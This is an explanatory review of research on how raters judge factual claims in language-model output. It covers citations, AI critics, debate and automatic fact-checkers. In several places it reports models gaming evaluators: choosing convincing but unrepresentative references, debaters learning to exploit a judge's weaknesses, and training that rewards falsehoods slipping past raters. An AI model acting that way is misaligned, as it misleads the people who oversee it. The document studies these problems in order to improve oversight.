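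Checking every claim in a report once costs about a hundred times as much as ranking the report. This estimate is probably too high for a typical report, because Huang and colleagues chose claims that were important or likely to be wrong, which tend to take longer to check. It would also be far too high for a question like the date of the treaty. But even at a tenth of the cost, few developers would check every claim in hundreds of thousands of training examples.

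They could check a sample instead. To test whether citations supported the claims, Hwang and colleagues had experts examine five to eight central claims in each report. At 17 minutes each, eight claims would take a little over two hours and cost about $67 at the lower rate. But if three of the report's 100 claims are false, a random sample of eight has only a 22% chance of including any of them. Choosing the claims that look most doubtful would improve the odds, though readers have little reason to doubt a plausible false claim.

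### Whether knowledge or effort is scarcer

For claims that a published source can settle, effort seems to be scarcer than knowledge. Huang's specialists had the knowledge and still approved at least a quarter of the altered claims, presumably because they couldn't examine every source closely. The data workers in the union's survey often felt they had too little time to be accurate. Knowledge still helps with such claims because it saves effort. A soil scientist knows which paper to open and can read it faster than a generalist.

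More time won't help a rater who doesn't know there is anything to look for. One of Xu's experts, comparing two answers about why people go bald, pointed out that both had left out genetics. A generalist with time and a web browser can correct the date of a treaty because the answer states it, but could verify every sentence about baldness without noticing that genetics was missing.

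## The case for judging sources instead of truth

Checking a claim is slow partly because the checker has to find the evidence. A developer can make the language model supply a source for each claim, then ask raters whether the source supports it. Researchers call this relation "attribution". Judging it takes careful reading but usually little knowledge of the subject, so raters who all lack the same knowledge could still give useful judgments.

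Suppose both answers about the Treaty of Tordesillas have to quote the page they rely on. Unless some page gives the wrong date, the answer with 1498 has to quote a page that says 1494 or one with no date. A rater who has never heard of the treaty can see that the quotation doesn't support the answer's date. If nine raters in ten read the quotations properly and the rest choose as before, the share who prefer 1498 falls from 56% to 5.6%. Mentioning the envoys also stops being an advantage, because that claim now needs a source too.

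### How WebGPT worked

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to answer questions in this way.

1. The model reads a summary that contains the question, the text of the current page and its own past actions.
2. It issues one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The software saves each quotation with the page's title and domain.
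3. It repeats these steps until it decides to stop or reaches a limit on actions or on the length of its quotations.
4. It writes an answer from the question and the saved quotations.

Raters then compared two answers to the same question. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and chose the better answer, treating unsupported claims as the most important consideration. They didn't have to research the facts themselves. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. A comparison took about ten minutes, and training used only their choice of the better answer.

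Nakano and colleagues give two main reasons for this design. They expect feedback to be more accurate, because claims can be technical or vague, and it is much easier to judge whether a set of sources supports a claim than whether the claim is true. They also expect feedback to be less noisy, because developers can describe the procedure more precisely and raters will agree more often.

The second reason matters less for plausible falsehoods, since raters who lack the same knowledge already tend to agree. The first matters a great deal, but Nakano and colleagues don't report a test in which raters judged the same answers with and without references. Their raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, but that figure is for overall preference, which also depends on usefulness and coherence. The exception for common knowledge is also a weakness, because a rater who is sure that the treaty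 dates from 1498 could accept the date without looking for a source.

The finished system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers 56% of the time to those of the humans who had demonstrated the browser, and 69% of the time to the top-voted Reddit answers. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the references and hired new raters, so the 69% doesn't depend on people being impressed by citations. They also suspected that the system invented fewer facts than GPT-3, but didn't test this directly because raters found subtle made-up facts hard to spot.

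### What counts as support

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that made raters' reading easier by attaching a short quotation to each answer. The software could force the quotation to match the source page word for word. Raters judged whether the answer was "plausible", meaning only that it was a sensible, on-topic reply, and whether it was "supported", meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them the whole answer was true. They had to reject an answer if they needed further information or happened to know that it was false.

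By this measure, 80% of the best version's answers to 115 short factual questions were both plausible and supported, compared with 83.5% for reference answers and evidence collected from people. On 121 questions that asked for an explanation, the best version reached 67%. When the system declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions its reward model scored lowest, the figures rose to about 90% for the factual questions and about 80% for the explanations.

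*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines attribution more strictly. A statement s, made at a given time, is attributable to a set of passages P if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". The time matters for statements such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago". If a sentence depends on an earlier conversation, the rater must first work out its full meaning. For example, "He was 25 years old" might mean that Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. That statement follows from a paragraph giving his date of birth and the album's release date.

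Judging attribution still takes some knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes. The running times of three films add up to that total, but a rater can confirm the claim only by knowing that those three films make up the trilogy.

The two definitions differ when the source itself is wrong. Suppose an answer correctly quotes a page that dates a treaty to 1498, and the historian rating the answer knows that date is false. Under Rashkin's definition she should accept the answer because it matches the page, while under GopherCite's instructions she should reject it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave out factual accuracy and suggest measuring the quality of sources separately. Their definition should produce more consistent verdicts, but it makes no use of what the historian knows.

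### When a supported answer is still misleading

If the answer that gives 1498 for the treaty quotes a page with the same year, both answers have support. Raters who judge only support then have no reason to prefer 1494, and they may again choose by style. The conflicting quotations might prompt them to look further, but they would get no such warning if both answers repeated the error.

Menick and colleagues measured the gap between support and truth by testing GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative when they judged the answers against lists of correct and incorrect ones. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The raters' comments suggest that they realised such answers weren't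 literally true but were applying the rule they had been given.

One remedy is for raters to judge whether a source is reliable as well as whether it supports the answer. WebGPT's raters did this, whereas GopherCite accepted whatever pages Google returned. WebGPT's answers to TruthfulQA were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, better than GPT-3 without a browser. GopherCite scored about the same as the model it was built from. WebGPT still found a source for the claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The two systems also differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

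Judging a source can also require knowledge that raters lack. Most people can tell a national archive from an anonymous blog, but few can tell whether a study of two medicines used a sound method. A list of approved sources would help with the treaty, but Menick and colleagues doubt that such a list could work in general, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim. Raters with access to good sources can also still reach wrong verdicts, as specialists in the DeepFact study did on claims in their own fields.

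Cherry-picked quotations are harder to deal with because a rater can judge each one correctly and still be misled. An answer might quote a real study accurately but leave out several others that failed to reproduce its result, and reading the quotation more carefully won't reveal them. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure encourages models to choose references that raters will find convincing, even if these don't fairly reflect the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and expected the problem to get worse with more capable models. Both teams suggest training a second model to look for evidence against the claim, which is already a form of AI help for raters.

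Some true claims have no passage to quote. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would require a list of every president's occupations. GopherCite would also be unlikely to find a page stating that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so the false answer is easier to support than the true one. The model could decline to answer, but then it would withhold correct answers. It could also argue from several sources or from common sense, but raters would have to judge the argument as well as read the quotations. Requiring support for every claim also doesn't prevent omissions, such as the missing genetics in the answers about baldness.

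### Citations that nobody opens

This assumes that raters read the sources. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked a question and compared answers from two models with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. For a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported its claim, then added the results to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes. Supporting and irrelevant citations were associated with almost the same increase in an answer's chance of winning, with coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273.

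Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. But if most voters had opened the links, irrelevant citations should have done much worse than supporting ones.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes another experiment, in which people who checked an answer's citations trusted it less. Suspicious people may check more often, but participants who checked random citations trusted those answers no more than answers without citations (average ratings of 7.55 and 7.73). That comparison included only 193 checked questions, so it could have missed a small difference.

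Researchers seem harder to impress with citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers who had access to the cited papers. An answer that led its rival by one standard deviation in number of citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. A similar lead in the variety of sources made it 1.8 points more likely to win. The analysis held variety and length constant, so the researchers may mainly have disliked repeated citations of the same few papers. They also may not have read the papers they had access to.

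Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four language models that couldn't open the sources. These models favoured varied citations more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. A reward model given only a link can't check the linked page either, but it can learn that answers with links tend to win. GopherCite's design partly avoids this problem because its reward model received the same quotation the raters had read. It could compare the quotation with the claim, though not with the rest of the page.

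### How well current systems cite

Search and research assistants now cite sources routinely, and their links mostly work. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with citations. Software then opened each link, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. These are four of the results:

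| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A rater who opened GPT-5.4's links but checked only whether each page was on topic would approve about 88% of the unsupported citations, assuming that every supporting page is also on topic. Many of the unsupported claims may still be true, since a page can omit a correct fact.

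When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on search steps and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though almost all the links remained valid and relevant. The method may exaggerate the failures, because it applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, including some the model may not have meant it to cover.

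Other tests give quite different figures. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 68% for AI search engines and 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode, which searches at length before writing a report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one benchmark on which results ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system reached 65% for citation quality. The tests use different questions, systems and rules for matching citations to claims, so no single figure describes current systems.

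*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined real conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with controlled tests, and counted all claims, including those without citations. The citation right after a claim supported it 30% to 46% of the time. Other citations in the same answer, and pages the system had found but not cited, supported some of the remaining claims. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of these pages. These claims also scored lower for factual accuracy, at 2.84 compared with 3.47 for ChatGPT claims that the adjacent citation supported. Support is therefore a useful sign of truth in ordinary use, even though support and truth diverged on TruthfulQA. Only 1% to 2% of citations were invented links.

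A simpler test gives the model a document and asks for a long answer based only on that document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced the best-known benchmark of this kind. It had 1,719 examples, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and an early top score of 83.6%, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues later replaced the language models that judge the answers with better ones, so newer scores aren't comparable with the old. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 with 69.6% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. An answer passes only if it is fully grounded in the document, so the share of individual claims that the document supports is probably higher than these scores.

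Cheng and colleagues also tested how well the same models answered factual questions from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on grounding and 30.7% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. Training a model to stay close to its sources may therefore do little to improve its answers when it has no source to read.

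## The case for giving raters AI help

A second AI system can help raters by searching for sources, pointing out a possible error or arguing against the answer, while leaving the verdict to the rater. Researchers call this scalable oversight or amplified oversight. Jain and colleagues use "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean checking a larger number of answers.

The approach works only if the help is easier to judge than the answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state this assumption in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* and give the example of code, where confirming a bug is easier than finding one. With factual claims, it depends on the kind of help. A rater shown an archive's page that dates the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1494 only has to read it. But if the assistant only writes that 1494 is right and 1498 is wrong, she has another statement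 she can't judge, one that would sound just as convincing with the dates swapped.

### Critics that look for mistakes

In early work at OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries of stories, news reports and Wikipedia articles, then asked people to find flaws in summaries with and without these critiques. With the critiques, people found about 50% more flaws. When the researchers had people write misleading summaries on purpose, raters with critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often.

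In one example, a summary describes a story about a quiet king called Steve as set in a medieval kingdom. According to a critique of the summary, the setting is a video game. A rater who has never heard of Minecraft could easily miss this. The critique gives her the fact she lacks, and she can confirm at least part of it by finding the words "Minecraft Steve" in the story.

The critic's knowledge limits which mistakes it can catch. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model both to write summaries and to criticise them, and expected the critic to be able to recognise any mistake that the writer could. Such a critic could catch the wrong date 1498 if the model had learned the right date, but probably not if it had learned the wrong one. They also found no clear sign that the gap between recognising a flawed answer and explaining the flaw was smaller in larger models, so a model may have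 relevant knowledge that it doesn't pass on to the rater.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained AI critics to review AI-written code. For code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the critics' reviews to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, mostly in tasks other than code. This is direct evidence that raters let mistakes into real training data and that AI can find some of them.

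But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so human judgement helped. A programmer can often test a reported bug by running the code, but a rater has no equally simple way to test a critic's claim that two medicines interact dangerously, and a false objection could persuade her to reject a true answer.

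Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when a critic helps a judge assess answers to programming problems and visual puzzles with known solutions. The judges were weaker AI models, not people. A critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, it cut the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected right ones. A single critique brought most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

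In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the answer much less often when it had a critique to read, and relied on the critic's word instead. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic has to know better than the judge and the judge has to check the critic's claims. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule, and they can't fully separate the effect of these conditions from that of general ability. If the same conditions apply to human raters, they are hard to meet together, because the raters who most need a better-informed critic are often the least able to check its claims.

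### Sending doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues tested AI help with factual claims, using the Gemini sentences on which single raters had been right 75.1% of the time. They built a checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. They ran it 50 times per sentence, dropped badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

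The checker matched the gold labels on 87.7% of sentences, well above single raters and their majority vote. But it was less accurate when it was less confident. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was at most 0.62, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority. Using people's verdicts on those 280 and the checker's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

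That gain of 1.6 points amounts to about 30 sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones. They didn't test the threshold on a separate set, which they list as a limitation.

Routing also can't correct the checker's confident mistakes. The reported figures imply that the checker got about 111 of the 280 doubtful sentences wrong and about 125 of the other 1,638, so more than half of its errors were on sentences that no person would see. If the checker assigns high confidence to a plausible false statement that raters also firmly believe, no person reviews it.

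### What to show the rater

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the checker could also help people with the doubtful sentences. This is a demanding test, since the checker was worse than people on them. They ran ten experiments with separate groups of raters, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different parts of the checker's output, and one saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. These are the results for single ratings on the 280 sentences:

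| What raters saw | All sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.)

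Raters' overall accuracy rose by a statistically clear margin only when they saw the checker's quotations without its reasoning or verdict. The quotations helped when the checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Even a checker that reaches the wrong verdict may have found a useful page, from which the rater can draw a better conclusion.

Reasoning and verdicts helped more when the checker was right, but raters over-relied on them, following wrong verdicts on sentences they would have judged better alone. This happened even though every display carried warnings that the material could be misleading. Raters also over-relied on the checker when they saw its verdict and confidence without the reasoning.

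In a further round, raters saw the quotations, and enough of them rated each sentence to take a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%, higher than both the checker alone and routing with unaided raters. About three quarters of the remaining errors were on sentences where the checker had been confident.

The improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may overstate the value of the quotations. The aided round was open to everyone who had taken part in earlier experiments, while the unaided verdicts came from the first wave, when raters had less practice. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed. The table's comparison between separate groups avoids most of this problem, so it is better evidence that the quotations helped.

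### What happened when raters improved

In a third wave, people from the same pool rated the full set of sentences again. Unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. On the doubtful sentences they were right 74.1% of the time, slightly above the 73.3% that less practised raters reached with quotations. Quotations no longer clearly improved accuracy, and the full output with reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered it from 74.1% to 70.0%.

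Some raters may have remembered sentences from earlier waves, but memory probably doesn't explain the whole rise of more than seven points. Jain and colleagues let earlier participants return and report no check for repeats. Each person typically rated 42 of the 1,918 sentences in the first wave and about 36 of 611 in the second. If raters received sentences at random, someone who had joined every wave would have seen perhaps 5% to 10% of the third-wave sentences before. Even if memory had corrected every mistake on those, it would have added at most about two and a half points.

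Repeats could matter more for the doubtful sentences, which the second wave used heavily. The share of repeats there might be 12% to 16%, which would explain most of the improvement if every repeat corrected a wrong rating. That seems unlikely, because recognising a sentence doesn't tell a rater whether her first verdict was correct. General practice at fact-checking is a better explanation, and Jain and colleagues mention that raters had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. The mix of returning raters may also have changed.

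The practice result suggests that the quotations mainly made up for raters' weak search skills. Raters who had learned to find good pages themselves no longer needed a system to find them. Quotations may still be worth showing to new raters, but not to save time, because every form of help made raters slower.

Paying raters a bonus for accuracy had less effect than practice. In another test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided accuracy on the doubtful sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance. The bonus seemed to help more on sentences that the checker got wrong, where unaided accuracy rose from about 61% to 67%. But it didn't reduce over-reliance among raters who saw reasoning and verdicts, so simple laziness doesn't explain why people follow a wrong assistant.

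### Explanations that are convincing and wrong

An earlier experiment found the same pattern with a simpler assistant. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Half the claims were true, and other people had written them all to be hard to verify. Each person judged 20 claims and saw one of five displays. Some saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and others saw ChatGPT's verdict on the claim with a short explanation, based on the same passages.

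| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People judged 74% of claims correctly with explanations, 73% with passages, and 59% with the claim alone. They took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. A developer who looked only at average accuracy and speed would miss this and choose explanations.

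Participants who over-relied on ChatGPT often said that its explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. When people recognized that an explanation was wrong, they most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a man's death and burial false and then gave details that confirmed it. The assistant was GPT-3.5, and newer models contradict themselves less often, so their remaining errors may be harder to notice.

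Whether explanations beat passages depends on how often the assistant is right. Let a be that share. Using the rates in the table, explanations give higher accuracy when

0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) > 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a),

which holds when a is above about 70%. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, just on the favourable side. The calculation assumes that people would respond in the same way to a better or worse assistant, and with only 16 people per display the rates are rough.

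Average accuracy is also the wrong measure of how well an assistant catches plausible falsehoods. An assistant that is right on 95% of all claims may do much worse on the false ones that raters would otherwise approve, particularly if it learned from the same texts as the model that wrote them. A majority vote would make this worse. If five raters saw the same wrong explanation and each still had a 35% chance of being right, their majority would be right about 24% of the time.

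### Two AIs arguing before a judge

Another way to limit over-reliance is to give the rater a second assistant that argues the opposite. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers, each attacks the other's arguments, and a judge decides which is right. Training can then reward the winner. If refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, honest arguments should win even when the judge knows less than the debaters.

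Much of the best-known evidence comes from reading tests. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a version in which both debaters read a text and argue for opposing answers to a question about it, while the judge sees only the debate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges in this position did better with a debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and found that it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

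In a reading test, the judge lacks only the text, which the debaters can quote. She can understand the quotations, so the debate helps partly by finding the right lines for her. Many raters lack background knowledge instead. A rater checking the treaty's date would be in much the same position as the judge, because a debater could quote a page that gives 1494. But a rater comparing the two medicines could read quotations from both sides and still not know which study had the sounder method.

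Si and colleagues showed readers arguments for and against a claim, as in a one-round debate. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history by number of wins. The argument for it only repeated the claim, and the argument against it was that he ranked fifth. Readers who didn't know his ranking had to choose between two confidently stated numbers, and some chose the wrong one.

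The opposing outputs in Jain's experiment neither misled raters nor helped them. Raters may have ignored them because the display that included them had twice as much text as the next longest. The researchers also hadn't trained their model to argue both sides.

### Debates about facts since 2025

Two newer studies had people judge longer debates about facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In the consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random.

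Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate. With a single adviser, average accuracy changed little, from 61.4% to 60.0%, but the adviser had large effects in both directions. Among judges who started with the right answer and heard an adviser argue for the wrong one, 49.3% were still right at the end. Among those who started with the wrong answer and heard an adviser argue for the right one, 74.7% changed their minds.

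Across all sessions, whether the adviser and the judge agreed or disagreed, judges ended up right 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. These figures are close to the 87% and 35% for ChatGPT's explanations, although the models, the claims and the format were all different. They also give almost the same threshold for when a single adviser would do better than a debate. If judges kept responding at these rates, the adviser would have to be right more than about 70% of the time.

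Consultancy understates how much a single AI assistant would help raters, because it makes the adviser argue for the wrong side half the time, and real assistants are wrong much less often. But debate has an advantage on the claims that matter most here, those that a single assistant would get confidently wrong. On these claims, a debate still shows the rater the right answer, provided the opposing model can make a good case for it.

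People also already had firm beliefs about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Each participant judged one claim before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the debaters had no hidden text to quote. This setup is closer to the position of a rater who knows little about the subject.

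Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The rise with debate is statistically clear, but part of it only brought an unusually low starting score back to the 50% expected from guessing. Because the debate group had about 90 people, 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Accuracy after debate was 61.3% in a pooled analysis that included people from the group-discussion experiments. Judgements with a confidence of 85 or above on a 100-point scale were correct 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

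Carro and colleagues also combined the judges' votes, giving more weight to confident votes. Group accuracy went from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest in the study. But the researchers had balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a mistaken general belief. A developer whose raters nearly all share the same mistake might see a much smaller gain, because few votes would be correct to begin with.

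### Supplying a fact or replacing a judgement

The best argument for AI help is that many of the facts raters lack are already published. An assistant can show a rater the right passage and still leave the verdict to her. The quotations in Jain's second wave worked this way, and raters stayed independent enough to do no worse when the checker was wrong.

Specialists can even use an AI's verdict without simply deferring to it. In the DeepFact study, Huang and colleagues report that specialists mostly kept their correct verdicts when the AI system was wrong. When the system was right about a hidden claim they had misjudged, they corrected themselves about 80% of the time in the first review. These specialists knew their fields, saw the evidence behind each verdict and had plenty of time. The people in Si's and Rahman's experiments usually didn't know the subject well, and wrong advice misled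 them far more often.

Critics can point out that the raters who most need AI help are also the most likely to copy it. The developer would then be paying for human ratings that give little protection, as it does when raters secretly ask a chatbot.

This objection is strong against showing verdicts and persuasive explanations to people who don't know the subject, but much weaker against showing them quotations, at least when a short passage can settle the claim. When people need background knowledge to understand the evidence, debate currently seems the better form of help, though human judges have benefited only modestly from it so far.

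Training on assisted ratings could also make the help less effective over time, because it rewards a model for falsehoods that get past both the rater and the assistant. Carro and colleagues mention early experiments with AI judges that had mixed results. In one, training through debate improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, debate training reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

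A developer can measure how much its raters rely on the assistant by giving some of them deliberately wrong help on statements the developer already knows to be true or false, while others judge the same statements without help. If the raters given wrong help do clearly worse, they are following the assistant instead of checking it.

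## The case for automatic fact-checking

The remaining response is to stop using people to judge facts. Raters would still judge tone, clarity and usefulness, while an automatic fact-checker would split each answer into claims, search for evidence and produce a score for training. Software can check every claim in hundreds of thousands of answers, which no developer could afford to have experts do. It can also search for evidence on confident claims as readily as on hesitant ones. In Jain's study at Google DeepMind, the checker alone was more accurate than the raters' majority vote.

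### From an answer to a score

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) described a method that many later checkers follow. Suppose a chatbot writes: "Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1498. Their envoys had haggled for months over where the dividing line should run."

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information. Here they might be that Spain and Portugal signed the treaty, that they signed it in 1498, that it drew a dividing line, and that the envoys haggled for months.
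2. Software searches a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, for passages related to each claim.
3. A language model reads the passages with the claim and labels the claim true or false. Suppose the passages confirm the signing and the dividing line, give 1494 as the date, and don't mention how long the envoys talked. The checker then counts two claims as supported and two as unsupported.
4. The score is the supported share, 2/4 or 50%.

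A plain answer that gives 1494 contains two claims, both supported, and scores 100%. In general, the factual precision of an answer y is

f(y) = (claims in y that the source supports) / (all claims in y),

and a model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answers, leaving out refusals.

Splitting the answer into individual claims matters because true and false claims often appear in the same sentence. In Min's data, about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported claims.

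*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps the original's three assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, every claim counts equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Equal weighting is the easiest to exploit. If the chatbot added sixteen true remarks about Spain and Portugal, its answer would score 18/20, or 90%, with the wrong date still in it.

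Min and colleagues first had freelancers check AI-written biographies of 183 people against English Wikipedia. The freelancers found support for 42.5% of the claims by InstructGPT, 58.3% of those by ChatGPT and 71.5% of those by the search-based Perplexity AI. Checking one biography cost about $4. The researchers then automated the process, and their best versions came within two percentage points of the freelancers' scores.

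That figure compares average scores, in which wrong approvals and wrong rejections can cancel out. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model did, but its average score was less accurate because most of its errors were approvals of unsupported claims. A developer who only wants to rank models may prefer the checker with the more accurate average. For training, the individual verdicts matter more, and wrong approvals let plausible falsehoods through.

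### Checkers compared with hired raters

In 2024 Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, a checker that rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, searches Google several times and has a language model reason about the results. Jerry Wei and colleagues described it in *Long-form factuality in large language models* and compared it with Min's freelancers on about 16,000 claims. The two agreed on 72% of them. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves on the open web, and sided with SAFE in 76 and with the freelancers in 19. SAFE also cost about a twentieth as much as the freelancers.

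If those 100 cases were typical, SAFE was right and the freelancers wrong on about 21% of all the claims. But the freelancers worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers used the whole web, so the researchers could mark a freelancer wrong for correctly reporting that Wikipedia didn't support a claim, if another site did. The comparison also left out the claims on which SAFE and the freelancers agreed, so it couldn't reveal any mistakes they shared.

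In a second comparison, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 640 examples from four existing datasets in which people had labeled whether one text was factually consistent with another. Four language models, each given four different prompts, labeled the examples again. Where the models' combined label contradicted the original, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label.

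They found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of the examples, depending on the collection. In one case, the source text called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the dataset marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with it. When the models disagreed with a label, the reported rates imply that the label was right slightly more often than the models were (in about 98 of 182 cases). But when the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, it was wrong over two thirds of the time.

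Nahum and colleagues also hired new crowd workers, whose agreement with each other was barely above chance, at 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.71, but that figure measures its agreement with itself across four prompts, which shows consistency more than accuracy. The workers had only minimal qualifications. They also had both texts in front of them, so they failed because they didn't read carefully, not because they lacked any facts. The study is therefore good evidence for replacing careless labelling with software, but it is less relevant to claims whose evidence someone still has to find.

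### Training on a checker's scores

A checker's scores can replace raters' choices in preference training. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues had a model write several answers to the same prompt, scored them with FActScore, and treated the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained the model on these preferences with direct preference optimisation. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model had an error rate 58% lower than Llama 2's RLHF-trained chat version in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions.

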